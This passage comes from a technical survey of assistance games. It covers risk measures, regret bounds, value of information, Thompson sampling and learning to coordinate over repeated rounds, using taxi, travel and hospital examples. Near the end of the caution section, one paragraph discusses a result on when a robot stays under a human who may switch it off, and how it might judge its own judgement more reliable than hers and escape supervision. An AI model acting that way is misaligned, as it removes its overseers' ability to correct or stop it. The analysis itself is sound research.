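An equilibrium need not solve the coordinator's problem. Suppose p = 0.7, B is the default, and easy-going passengers speak up. This plan is an equilibrium when the taxi averages over types. If the taxi alone switched its default to A, easy-going passengers would still name A, and cautious passengers, who are used to staying silent, would end up on the wrong route. So neither side gains by changing alone, even though the best plan would lower the pair's regret from 0.7 to 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related distinction between computing the best pair of policies and getting two real players to coordinate on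 it.

### Do common risk measures satisfy the axioms?

Capponi and colleagues require risk measures to satisfy standard axioms, three of which matter here. A measure must be monotone, so a plan that costs more in every outcome never gets a lower score. Adding a sure cost must raise the score by exactly that amount. The measure must also be convex, so the score of a mixture of two plans is never higher than the same mixture of their scores.

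Mean-variance, used for the taxi, satisfies the second and third axioms but can violate the first, as in the example of the two airport roads. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) proves more generally, for trading, that mean-variance treats sure amounts correctly but violates both monotonicity and consistency over time.

The theorem still holds despite this failure if only the human uses mean-variance. The proof requires only ρ_M to be monotone, since each type compares her own scores. If the machine uses mean-variance across types, the theorem can fail. Suppose the two types are equally likely, q = 1, and ρ_M is the mean of the two scores plus their variance. Among plans without randomisation, the coordinator's only solution makes B the default and tells the easy-going passenger to ask for B, which she would have got anyway. Asking raises her score from 36 to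 37, closer to the cautious passenger's 40, and so reduces the variance. She would rather ask for A and score 35, so the solution is not an equilibrium.

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) studies the smallest change that makes mean-variance monotone, which is to let a person disregard part of an unusually good outcome. Suppose a road takes an hour nine times out of ten and 30 minutes the tenth time. Under ordinary mean-variance, a cautious passenger with λ = 0.05 scores it at 61.05, so she would prefer a road that always takes an hour, which scores 60. Under the corrected measure she counts the fast trip as about 49 minutes, which lowers the score to 59.4, so she accepts the road with the occasional fast trip. However, making the fast trip even faster would leave her score unchanged, so the corrected measure is still not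 strictly monotone, as *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out. A machine that used it across types would therefore satisfy the weaker theorem but not necessarily the original one.

Value at risk violates a different axiom, convexity. At the 5% level, it is the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds at most 5% of the time. Suppose each of two roads independently has a 4% chance of a 100-minute delay. The value at risk is zero on either road. If a trip uses half of each road, and each half has a 4% chance of a 50-minute delay, the chance of at least one delay is 7.8% and the value at risk rises to 50 minutes. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, describes this lack of convexity as the measure's main drawback, because spreading a risk can increase its value at risk. The theorem does not depend on convexity, so value at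 risk is no worse than CVaR for applying it.

| Risk measure | Monotone | Convex | Strictly monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR below level 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value at risk | Yes | No | No |
| Mean-variance | No | Yes | No |

The original theorem therefore holds for the average and for exponential utility, provided every type has positive prior probability. For CVaR, the worst case and value at risk, we can rely only on the weaker version.

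### Risks that do not separate over time

The theorem compares complete strategies, and finding the best one is a separate problem. A planner normally works backwards from the last step, scoring the remaining steps without regard to earlier ones. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that risk does not generally separate over time in this way.

Route A illustrates the size of the resulting error. Suppose it has two legs, each with a mean of 15 minutes and a variance of 100, and traffic on the second leg always matches traffic on the first. The variance of the whole trip is then 400. A planner that scored the legs separately would give each one 15 + 0.05 × 100 = 20 for the cautious passenger, or 40 in total. Route B also scores 40, so the planner would rate the routes equally, although A's true score is 50.

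Independent legs would remove this error but not the whole difficulty. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give an example in which a planner can take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second payment of 0 or 1, but the total must not vary. A planner that remembers the first result can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. A planner that sees only the current state has to decline the gamble and earns nothing. Oddly, the mean-variance criterion leads the first planner to give up a payment after a lucky start to keep the total steady.

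Remembering the total makes better plans possible, but they can still be hard to find. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets a given target for the mean and a given limit on the variance, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that there was no efficient method for optimising the mean and variance of a total over a fixed number of steps, and proposes one.

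The coordinator therefore has to track the cost so far as well as the state and the belief. If the types count costs differently, because one minds tolls and another minds traffic lights, it needs a separate running total for each type. The planning problem can then become much larger than the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtained for the risk-neutral game.

Switching to CVaR does not solve this. Pichler and colleagues cite a result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, only the average and the worst case can be calculated exactly by applying the same measure step by step. A popular shortcut for CVaR instead adjusts the level α during the journey. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a case in which this shortcut picks an action whose value it calculates as 100 when the true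 value is 0, and shows that the error has no upper limit.

When the human's α is unknown, the shortcut has a further problem. It can fail to produce a single policy that works for every starting level, although part of the shortcut's appeal is that it seems to do so. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs an example in which people who start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same adjusted level. Each needs a different action there, so a policy that depends only on the state and the adjusted level cannot work for all three.

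Exponential utility avoids these problems, but a machine that does not know the human's risk parameter still has to plan for several values of it at once.

### The simulation with three types

Capponi and colleagues calculate regret for a taxi with three possible types of passenger, who differ in risk aversion. They compare three policies. Under the machine-neutral policy, the taxi acts alone and ignores risk. Under the machine-average policy, it acts alone but uses the average risk coefficient under the prior. Under the human-machine policy, the passenger's actions also guide the taxi.

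The human-machine policy has the lowest regret and the machine-neutral policy the highest, which largely follows from the definitions. The mean-variance score is linear in λ, so a taxi that uses the average coefficient also minimises the average score over types. No other policy without communication can therefore have a lower average regret. The human-machine policy can do at least as well, because the best pair can always choose not to communicate.

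The simulation shows more about how regret depends on the prior. Making one type more likely can raise regret at first and then lower it. Adding a third passenger to the two-route example shows why. This passenger ignores variance and scores A at 30 and B at 35. With the three types equally likely and q = 1, average regret is 3.33 for the machine-neutral policy, 2.33 for the machine-average policy and 0.33 for the human-machine policy.

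Now suppose the cautious type has probability c and the other two types split the rest equally. When c is below 0.26, the machine-average taxi takes A and its regret is 10c. Above 0.26, it takes B and its regret is 3.5(1 − c), which falls as c grows because more passengers get the route they want. Its regret peaks at 2.59, at the switch from A to B. Equal probabilities, the most uncertain prior by the usual measures, give a lower regret of 2.33. The human-machine policy's regret peaks at c = 1/2, while the machine-neutral taxi never switches and its regret rises to 10. Regret therefore depends on how close the machine is to changing its plan as well as on how uncertain it is. Other rules for acting under uncertainty about preferences would switch at a different value of c.

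### From one journey to many

Capponi and colleagues compute regret for a given prior, set of types and length of journey. They do not prove a bound on how regret grows with the number of rounds T. Extending the two-route example can show what such a bound might look like, though this goes beyond the paper.

Suppose the same passenger takes T trips, her type never changes, and travel times on different trips are independent, so her mean-variance scores add across trips. If she never communicates and the taxi cannot observe her scores, it learns nothing, and regret is T times the single-trip value, or 1.4T at p = 0.7.

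Suppose the passenger can speak up, which adds 1 to regret. The best default on the first trip is then A. A cautious passenger names B, and the taxi remembers her choice. A passenger who says nothing is easy-going and wants A. The total expected regret is 0.3, however many trips she takes. If the taxi forgot her choice after each trip, a cautious passenger would have to speak up every time, and expected regret over T trips would be 0.3T.

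A longer relationship also makes it worth accepting a larger loss to be understood. Suppose that speaking reduces a passenger's utility by 5 and the default is B. An easy-going passenger on a single trip stays silent, because A would save her only 2. With three trips ahead she would save 6, so she speaks on the first one, even though this leaves her worse off that day. The assistance game creates the same incentive to teach. Once T exceeds q/2, either type will speak up against the wrong default, and total regret is at most q times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than q/2.

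The regret bound remains constant in T even if the passenger sometimes forgets to speak. If a cautious passenger fails to speak on one trip in five, independently each time, she takes the wrong route 0.25 times on average before correcting the taxi. Each wrong trip adds 10 to the regret, so the expected regret at p = 0.7 and q = 1 rises from 0.3 to 1.05.

But the bound requires a fixed type. If her risk attitude were redrawn at random before every trip, the taxi could not use what it had learned, and regret would again grow by 0.3 per trip. Her choice must also reveal her type, which it does here because there are only two types and they differ only in λ. If her preferences could also explain the choice, the taxi would learn from one request which of these two roads to take, but not how much risk she would accept on a third. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), a later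 paper that shares two authors with this model, studies the narrower task of learning an investor's risk aversion from her choices.

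## How the machine's uncertainty about preferences affects regret

In the two-route example, a taxi that could not hear from its passenger lost up to 5/3 per trip by not knowing her type. But a machine can be very unsure of a person's type and still lose nothing, when every type she might be would want it to do the same thing.

### The value of knowing the type

Suppose an assistant books a weekend trip for a client who loves hiking with probability 0.8 and hates it with probability 0.2.

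| Trip | Reward if she loves hiking | Reward if she hates it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain hike | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Seaside town | 7 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Museum city | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With only the prior to go on, the hike is best on average and earns 8. An assistant that knew her type would book the hike or the museums accordingly and earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The difference of 0.8 is the expected value of perfect information, the most it would be worth paying to learn her type before booking. It is also the expected full-information regret of acting on the prior alone:

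Σ p(θ) max r(a; θ) − max Σ p(θ) r(a; θ).

The first maximum picks an action for each type, and the second picks one action for all of them.

If a* is the best action on average, the expression equals Σ p(θ) [max r(a; θ) − r(a*; θ)]. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only when a* is the best action for every type with positive probability. Uncertainty can therefore be harmless, as in an example from Capponi and colleagues where the best routes for an easy-going and a cautious passenger start along the same roads. The passenger has no reason to signal anything until the routes split.

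The value of perfect information can rise and then fall as one type becomes more likely, as regret does in the taxi simulation. For the trips, this value peaks at 2, when the two types are equally likely.

On each trip, the expected regret of a machine that always takes the best action for its current belief equals the value of perfect information under that belief. On average, new observations cannot raise this value, because they don't make the machine's best choice worse or change the expected result with full information. Total expected regret over T trips is therefore at most 0.8T, and is lower only if the machine learns something that changes its bookings.

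### When a question is worth asking

The assistant could ask whether she likes hiking. If her answer is right 90% of the time, a "no" lowers the probability that she loves hiking to 0.31, and the seaside becomes the best choice. The average reward after asking is 8.3, so the question is worth 0.3. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, a "no" lowers the probability to 0.5, where the hike and the seaside are equally good. The assistant then has no reason to change its plan after either answer, so the question is worth nothing, even though her answer removes about a quarter of the uncertainty, measured in bits.

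Two recent methods for language-model agents use this calculation instead of asking questions until the model's confidence reaches a threshold. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In a game that mixed animals with diseases, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

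In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat the conversation as an assistance game and also account for what the agent would learn by acting and being corrected. On a household planning task, their agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When the user could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often brought no benefit. General-purpose reasoning agents adapted less well, and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. A language model played the user in these tests, so the results depend on how well it imitates people.

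Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue questions that help only in combination. Two separate answers, each right 80% of the time, are together worth 0.32 to the travel assistant, because two "no"s would switch the booking to the museums. A one-step rule assigns the first question a value of zero, so the assistant asks neither.

### The entropy bound

Over many rounds, regret depends on how long the machine remains likely to pick the wrong action. More possible preference types give it more to rule out, but the number of parameters it must learn can matter more than the number of types. For example, if every trip's value is a weighted sum of price, comfort and scenery, the machine has only three weights to learn, and what it learns from one trip helps it value the others. It needs fewer observations if its prior is concentrated near the truth. The observations must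 also distinguish between the types. Measured by the average log-likelihood ratio, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides about 88 times as much evidence as one that is right 55% of the time.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, combine these influences in one bound. Thompson sampling draws a type at random from the machine's current belief and takes the action that would be best for that type. In the first round the travel assistant would therefore book the hike with probability 0.8 and the museums with probability 0.2, and never the seaside. The bound on its expected regret is

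√(Γ̄ · H(A\*) · T).

A\* is the best action for the true type, and H(A\*) = −Σ P(A\* = a) log P(A\* = a) is its entropy under the machine's prior. The entropy is zero when one action is certain to be best, and equals the logarithm of the number of actions when all are equally likely to be best.

Γ̄ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which is the square of a round's expected regret divided by the information the machine expects to gain in that round about A\*. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes Γ̄ as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the best action. If rewards differ by at most 1, Γ̄ is at most half the number of actions. It is at most d/2 when rewards are linear in d features, and at most 1/2 when the machine learns after each round what every action would have earned.

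By definition, the expected regret in a round is the square root of the product of the information ratio and the information gained. For a fixed total amount of information, the sum of these square roots is largest when the machine gains the same amount each round, so total regret over T rounds is at most √(Γ̄ · T · total information). The machine cannot gain more information about the best action than its initial uncertainty about it, H(A\*).

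The table gives the bound for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

| Prior on the best action | Entropy | Unrelated actions | Three linear features | Every reward revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equally likely | 2.30 | 339 | 186 | 107 |
| 90% on one, the rest equal | 0.54 | 165 | 90 | 52 |
| 99% on one, the rest equal | 0.08 | 62 | 34 | 20 |

Uncertainty about preferences affects the bound only through uncertainty about which action is best. If a thousand possible types of human share the same best action, the entropy and the bound are both zero, as is the value of perfect information. Unlike that value, entropy does not depend on how much a wrong action loses. If two actions are equally likely to be best and the wrong one loses 0.0001 per round, regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 1, but the bound with Γ̄ = 1 is about 83.

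Later papers extend the result. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) states the bound for any algorithm, using that algorithm's own information ratio. When actions are continuous, such as room temperatures, H(A\*) can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) replaces H(A\*) with the entropy of a rounded version of the unknown parameter. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) lets the best action change over time and uses the entropy rate, which is small when past best actions predict the next one. If a person's preferences are drawn independently every round, past best actions do not help predict the next one, and the bound grows linearly with T.

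### When the machine sees actions instead of rewards

Russo and Van Roy assume that the reward is a known function of what the machine observes. This assumption doesn't hold for an assistant that observes only what a person does, because the function that turns outcomes into rewards is unknown.

When the machine sees rewards, it can usually detect large mistakes, because trying an action that would earn much more for one type than for another helps to tell them apart. Human actions may not reveal such differences. For example, two passengers may behave identically in the taxi even though a wrong turn would greatly upset one and hardly bother the other.

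The proof still works when the machine observes the person's actions instead of rewards, as long as the information ratio is bounded. Suppose the machine has two actions, the wrong one loses 1, and after each round the person gives an independent hint that is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. A calculation similar to Russo and Van Roy's, though not in their paper, shows that the ratio for Thompson sampling is at most 1/(2ε²). This limit is 1/2 for perfect hints, the same as when the machine sees every reward. It is 0.78 for hints that are right 90% of the time and 50 for hints that are right 55% of the time. If the types are equally likely, the corresponding regret bounds at T = 10,000 are 74 and 589. Actual regret is lower because the hints keep coming whatever the machine does, and total regret stays bounded as T grows.

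If ε is zero, she acts the same way whatever her type. The machine then gains no information and the ratio has no upper limit, as with the silent passenger in the two-route example.

The machine also needs a correct prior and the correct probability of each hint for each type. The original theorem also assumes that observations in different rounds are independent once the type is known. This assumption fails if the person is still learning what she likes or changes how she communicates after seeing what the machine does.

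### When the prior is wrong

Under Bayes' rule, a type that starts with probability zero stays at zero. If the travel assistant starts out certain that its client doesn't hate hiking, it treats her complaints as noise and keeps booking hikes. If she does hate hiking, its regret is 4T.

The entropy bound for this assistant is zero because the assistant is certain which action is best. The theorem still holds, since it averages regret over types using the assistant's own prior, which gives this client no weight.

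In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) show that Thompson sampling can perform badly when it gives the true model a very small prior probability. They study two actions and two possible models of the rewards, where the true model has prior probability p. Over T rounds, worst-case regret grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They prove upper and lower bounds that grow at these rates. The upper bounds assume that no single observation overwhelmingly favors one model over the other.

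In the hard case for a small p, the machine initially assigns the true model a probability of only p. One action gives an average reward of 1/2 under both models, so taking it doesn't help the machine learn which model is true. The other action gives a higher average reward under the true model and a lower one under the false model, but the machine at first tries it only about once every 1/p rounds. When p = 1/T, regret grows linearly with T. For T = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the machine has a 37% chance of never trying the better action, in which case its regret is about 354.

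Average regret can be low even if regret is high when an unlikely model of the human's preferences is true. For example, if that model has probability p = 0.01 and the machine acts for T = 10,000 rounds, regret under the model is about 1,000, ignoring constants, but this adds only 10 to the average.

A person can get the machine out of this trap by giving hints whatever it does, provided the machine starts with some probability on her true type. If her hints are right 90% of the time, about four of them typically raise that probability from 0.001 to even odds, but no number of hints can raise it from zero. It therefore makes sense to leave a little probability on types that seem unlikely. Liu and Li's martingale result also implies that the true type's probability has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

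### Three ways to choose without knowing the type

So far the machine has maximized average reward over types, but as in the taxi model, it could have its own attitude to risk that comes from the human. Three common rules would each lead it to choose a different one of the three trips.

| Trip | Average reward | Worst reward | Regret if she loves hiking | Regret if she hates it | Largest regret |
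|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain hike | **8** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Seaside town | 6.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | **3** |
| Museum city | 4 | **4** | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The expected-value rule picks the hike. The worst-case rule picks the museums, the trip with the highest minimum reward. Minimax regret measures how far each trip falls short of the best trip for each type, then picks the seaside, whose largest shortfall is smallest. The last two rules ignore the prior as long as both types remain possible, so they would make the same choices even if the assistant were 99% sure that its client loves hiking.

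Any of the three options can be best under CVaR across types, depending on α. With the prior at 0.8, the best option is the museums when α is below about 0.27, the seaside when α is between about 0.27 and 0.4, and the hike when α is above 0.4.

With finitely many types and actions, the minimax expected regret of an assistant that may choose at random equals the value of perfect information under the least favourable prior. In the example above, the assistant can book the hike a third of the time and the seaside otherwise. Its expected regret is then 2 for either type, which equals the peak value of perfect information found there.

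However, the rule has the awkward property that adding an option can change the assistant's choice even if the assistant doesn't pick the new option. Suppose the assistant could also book a chess weekend, worth 0 to someone who loves hiking and 10 to someone who hates it. The largest regrets are now 10 for the hike, 7 for the seaside, 6 for the museums and 10 for the chess weekend, so the assistant switches from the seaside to the museums.

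### Asking questions to reduce the largest regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses minimax regret to decide what to ask. The machine has only an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each action in each state. It finds the plan whose worst-case regret is smallest over all reward functions within those limits. It then asks whether one of the rewards is above the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the range. To choose that reward, it multiplies the width of each range by how often a plan uses that action in that state, and picks the largest product. The plan used for this count is either its own or the alternative against which its own has the most regret.

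One test used 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The largest possible regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when 67.8% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the reward ranges, remained. A strategy that always asked about the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger test on allocating computing resources between two servers, the method asked about 12% of the 900 rewards. The same questioning strategy asked about 68% when it was built around the worst case instead of regret.

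These results support the idea that a machine should learn only what could change its choice. They don't bound cumulative regret, because the machine asks all its questions before acting and asking them adds no regret. The simulated answers were also always correct. One wrong answer would permanently rule out the true reward, as a prior of zero would. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

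### Balancing the average against the worst cases

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), the machine has a posterior over reward functions, learned for example from a demonstration. It maximizes a weighted mix of the average reward and the CVaR across those functions. The CVaR term reflects the machine's caution about what the person wants and is not an estimate of her own risk attitude.

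In their first example, a factory can replace a machine's parts as the machine ages through four states. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions from the prior. The plan that maximized the average reward never replaced anything. The plan that considered only the worst 1% always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Plans that balanced these two goals gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

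In the second experiment, a machine watched one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white, but this required no detour from its starting point, so it was unclear how bad red was. The plan that maximized average reward took a shortcut through red cells. The most cautious plan avoided red completely when reward was measured relative to the demonstrator's. When reward was measured alone, the most cautious plan still crossed one red cell, because a long walk over white cells might also be bad. Both versions outperformed a risk-neutral method and a worst-case method.

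The calculation is a linear program, and solving it for a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against reward functions that the posterior includes.

### How cautious should the machine be?

The first argument against caution is that it lowers the average reward. At a prior of 0.8, the seaside yields 1.8 less than the hike on average, and the museums yield 4 less. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

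Caution can also prevent learning. Suppose the assistant books T trips and sees the reward after each one. Both types of client value the museums at 4, so an assistant that always books them never learns which type it has, and its expected regret is 4.8T. A single hike would reveal the client's type, so an assistant that books the hike first and then whatever suits her has a total expected regret of 0.8, regardless of T.

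That argument assumes that the client can recover from a bad hike. If the hike could injure her, the first booking may be the kind of irreversible mistake that Plaut and colleagues warn about. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should slow down or go around it, while a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can carry on. Caution also gives some protection against an overconfident prior, as long as the machine has not ruled out the true type.

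If the person is available, asking her may be better than gambling or hedging. But the machine asks only if it represents its uncertainty about her preferences. If it replaces its belief with a single best guess, it calculates the value of perfect information as zero and has no reason to consult her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result for a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human who may switch it off. If the human is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a robot that is unsure of her preferences may still estimate that her judgement is less reliable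 than its own.

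## Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A machine that learns from a person's actions has to know what those actions mean. In the taxi and travel examples, the machine knew this because the two players had agreed on their strategies or because it knew how often each type gives each answer. A pair that interacts thousands of times could instead develop a shared code as they go, but then each player is learning from a partner who is also changing. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented the first efficient algorithms with proven regret bounds for this problem.

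### The repeated game

The game has N possible preferences, n_H human actions and n_M machine actions. Before play begins, nature fixes a preference for each of the T rounds. Each round has three steps.

1. The human sees the current preference and acts.
2. The machine sees her action, but not her preference, and responds.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on both actions and the preference.

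The preferences can follow any pattern that doesn't depend on what happens during play, so the machine needs no prior over them. The human knows her preference, so after each round she can work out what any pair of actions would have earned. The machine observes only the reward it received. Even that is a strong assumption, because people don't usually rate everything a machine does for them.

A small example, not from the paper, shows how the algorithms work. A hospital patient has a red button and a green button, and a robot can bring her one of three trays.

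| Tray | Contents |
|---|---|
| Morning | coffee, bread, juice |
| Evening | soup, fruit, tea |
| Mixed | bread, juice, soup, fruit |

The patient wants one item at a time, and each of the six equally often. The reward is 1 if the tray contains the item and 0 otherwise. The buttons serve only as signals. The pair can earn 1 every time if one button means the morning tray and the other means the evening tray. Either button can have either meaning, but the patient and the robot have to agree on which is which.

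### Too many plans to compare

A human policy assigns a button to each preference, and a machine policy assigns a tray to each button. The hospital has 2^6 = 64 human policies and 3^2 = 9 machine policies, so there are 576 pairs. In general there are n_H^N · n_M^(n_H) pairs, or 10^20 with ten preferences and ten actions on each side.

A large number of plans makes computation hard but increases regret only slightly. A standard learning method keeps a score for each of K plans and favours those that have done well. Its regret over T rounds grows like √(T · log K), which is about 680 for 10^20 plans and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. But the method would have to update 10^20 scores in every round.

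Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first reduce the problem to choosing the machine's policy. Once that policy is fixed, the human's best policy is easy to find, because she only has to compare her n_H actions for each preference. This leaves n_M^(n_H) machine policies to consider. The hospital example has only nine, but there are 10^10 when each side has ten actions.

### Choosing trays as a covering problem

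A machine policy can be written as a set of pairs, such as {(red, morning), (green, evening)}. A set is allowed if it contains at most one tray for each button.

These allowed sets form a **matroid**, which has two properties. Every subset of an allowed set is also allowed. And if one allowed set is smaller than another, the larger one has an element that can be added to the smaller one to make a new allowed set. For example, {(red, mixed)} is smaller than {(red, morning), (green, evening)}, and adding (green, evening) to it makes a new allowed set.

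The value of a set S to a human with preference θ is the best reward it offers her:

V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_M; θ), over the pairs (a_H, a_M) in S.

This function is **submodular**, which means that adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. If no button brings a tray yet, linking the green button to the morning tray raises the average reward from 0 to 3/6. If the red button already brings the mixed tray, linking the green button to the morning tray raises the average reward only from 4/6 to 5/6, because coffee is the only item it adds.

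Submodularity makes good solutions easier to find, but not necessarily the best one. A greedy planner, which adds the most useful pair at each step, would start with the mixed tray because it contains four items. It could then reach only 5/6, whereas the morning and evening trays together give 1.

A sum of submodular functions is submodular, so the total reward over T rounds has the same structure as the reward in one round. Methods for maximising submodular functions online therefore apply to the whole game.

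### Where the factor of 63% comes from

*Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023) supplies the method. The planner first works with fractional plans, which give each button a set of weights over the trays. When every reward is 0 or 1, a fractional plan's score for an item is the total weight on the button-tray pairs that provide it, capped at 1. This score is concave in the weights, so standard algorithms can choose fractional plans with regret of about √T. The planner then rounds the fractional plan to a real one, which in this game it can do by drawing one tray at random for each button, using the weights as probabilities.

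The rounding loses some value. Suppose both buttons have weight 1/2 on the morning tray and 1/2 on the evening tray. Every item, including coffee, then has a total weight of 1, so the fractional plan has a perfect score. But rounding gives both buttons the evening tray with probability 1/4, so coffee is available only 3/4 of the time. This plan and the best one therefore have the same fractional score of 1.

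With k buttons, each with weight 1/k on a suitable tray, the chance that at least one button gets a suitable tray is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k.

This is 0.75 for two buttons, 0.70 for three and 0.65 for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. No other arrangement of the weights gives a lower value, so rounding keeps at least 63% of the fractional score on average. A real plan's fractional score is never below its true value, so the benchmark in the fractional problem is at least as high as the real one. The planner's regret at γ = 1 − 1/e is therefore at most γ times the regret of the fractional method.

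The argument extends to rewards between 0 and 1 by splitting them into levels. For example, if three pairs would earn 1, 0.6 and 0.2, a set's value is 0.4 if it contains the best pair, plus 0.4 if it contains either of the best two, plus 0.2 if it contains any of the three. Each level is a 0-or-1 problem, so each keeps at least 63% of its score.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this method to show that a planner who controls both players has regret of order n_H · √(T · log n_M) at γ = 1 − 1/e.

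### Why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more

With more buttons and trays, the hospital problem becomes the maximum-coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a list so that they cover as many elements as possible. The elements are the items the patient may want, the sets are the trays, and k is the number of buttons. She can get an item exactly when one of the k chosen trays contains it.

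Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that maximum coverage is hard to approximate. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists of sets in which some k sets cover every element from lists in which no k sets cover much more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the elements. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to show that 1 − 1/e is the best factor an efficient learning algorithm can guarantee.

Suppose an efficient algorithm had sublinear regret at γ = 0.7, with a bound that grew only polynomially with the size of the game. Someone with a coverage problem could turn it into a hospital game, draw the patient's wishes at random, run the algorithm until its average regret was small, and then check every plan it had used. If some k trays cover every item, there is a reasonable chance that one of these plans provides more than two-thirds of the items, which no plan can do if no k trays cover that many. The algorithm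 would therefore give an efficient randomised method for an NP-hard problem. This would imply that RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

The result concerns the hardest games, which require many human actions. With two buttons and three trays, a planner can score all nine machine policies, so it does not need fractional plans or rounding and can compete with the full benchmark.

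### What the factor costs

If the best fixed pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the theorems guarantee a long-run average of only about 0.57. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 5,700 instead of 9,000, and the difference of 3,300 does not count as regret.

A machine may meet the guarantee without responding to the human at all. In the hospital example, the best pair earns 1 per round, so the guarantee is 0.63. A robot that ignores the buttons and always brings the mixed tray earns 0.67.

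Actual performance can be much better than the guarantee. Si Salem and colleagues tested their method on five kinds of problem, including choosing whom to target in a social network so that a message spreads widely. The method always earned more than 63% of an upper limit on the best possible reward, and usually came close to that limit. However, none of the problems were assistance games, and a single planner made all the decisions.

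### From one planner to two learners

In the real game, nobody controls both players, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human simulate the planner. Before each round, her algorithm uses all past preferences to compute a plan for both players, and she follows her half of it. She ignores what the machine has actually done. The machine cannot see the plan, so it learns from its rewards how to respond to each of her actions.

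To bound the pair's regret, they add and subtract the reward that the planner would have earned:

γ · best fixed pair − actual reward = (γ · best fixed pair − planner's reward) + (planner's reward − actual reward).

The first bracket is the planner's own regret. The second is the cost of coordination, and it comes entirely from the machine's responses, because the human acts exactly as the plan requires. As long as the plan stays the same, the machine is competing with one fixed policy. When the plan changes, the machine has to learn a new one. Tracking regret measures this kind of loss, since it compares a learner with a benchmark that can change a limited number of times. The result is

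assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + machine's tracking regret with S switches + δT,

where δ is the largest probability that the planner switches more than S times. If that happens, the pair can lose at most 1 per round, which accounts for the last term. Setting δ = 1/T makes this term equal to 1.

The human should therefore change her plan rarely, and the machine should adapt quickly when she does. To make the planner more stable, we can use a method that seldom changes its fractional plan and draw the random numbers for rounding once, before the first round, so that the same fractional plan always produces the same actual plan. The planner then switches plans about √T times, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions, and its regret still grows like √T.

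The machine runs a separate learner for each human action. Each learner uses an algorithm called Fixed-Share, which gives more weight to responses that have produced higher rewards. It also keeps moving a little weight back to all the others, so a response that used to be bad can regain weight quickly after a switch.

The decomposition works with any planner and any γ. In a game with few human actions, the planner could score every machine policy and still switch rarely, a kind of learning that Altschuler and Talwar (2018) study in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*. The pair would then have sublinear regret at γ = 1, although Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not state this case.

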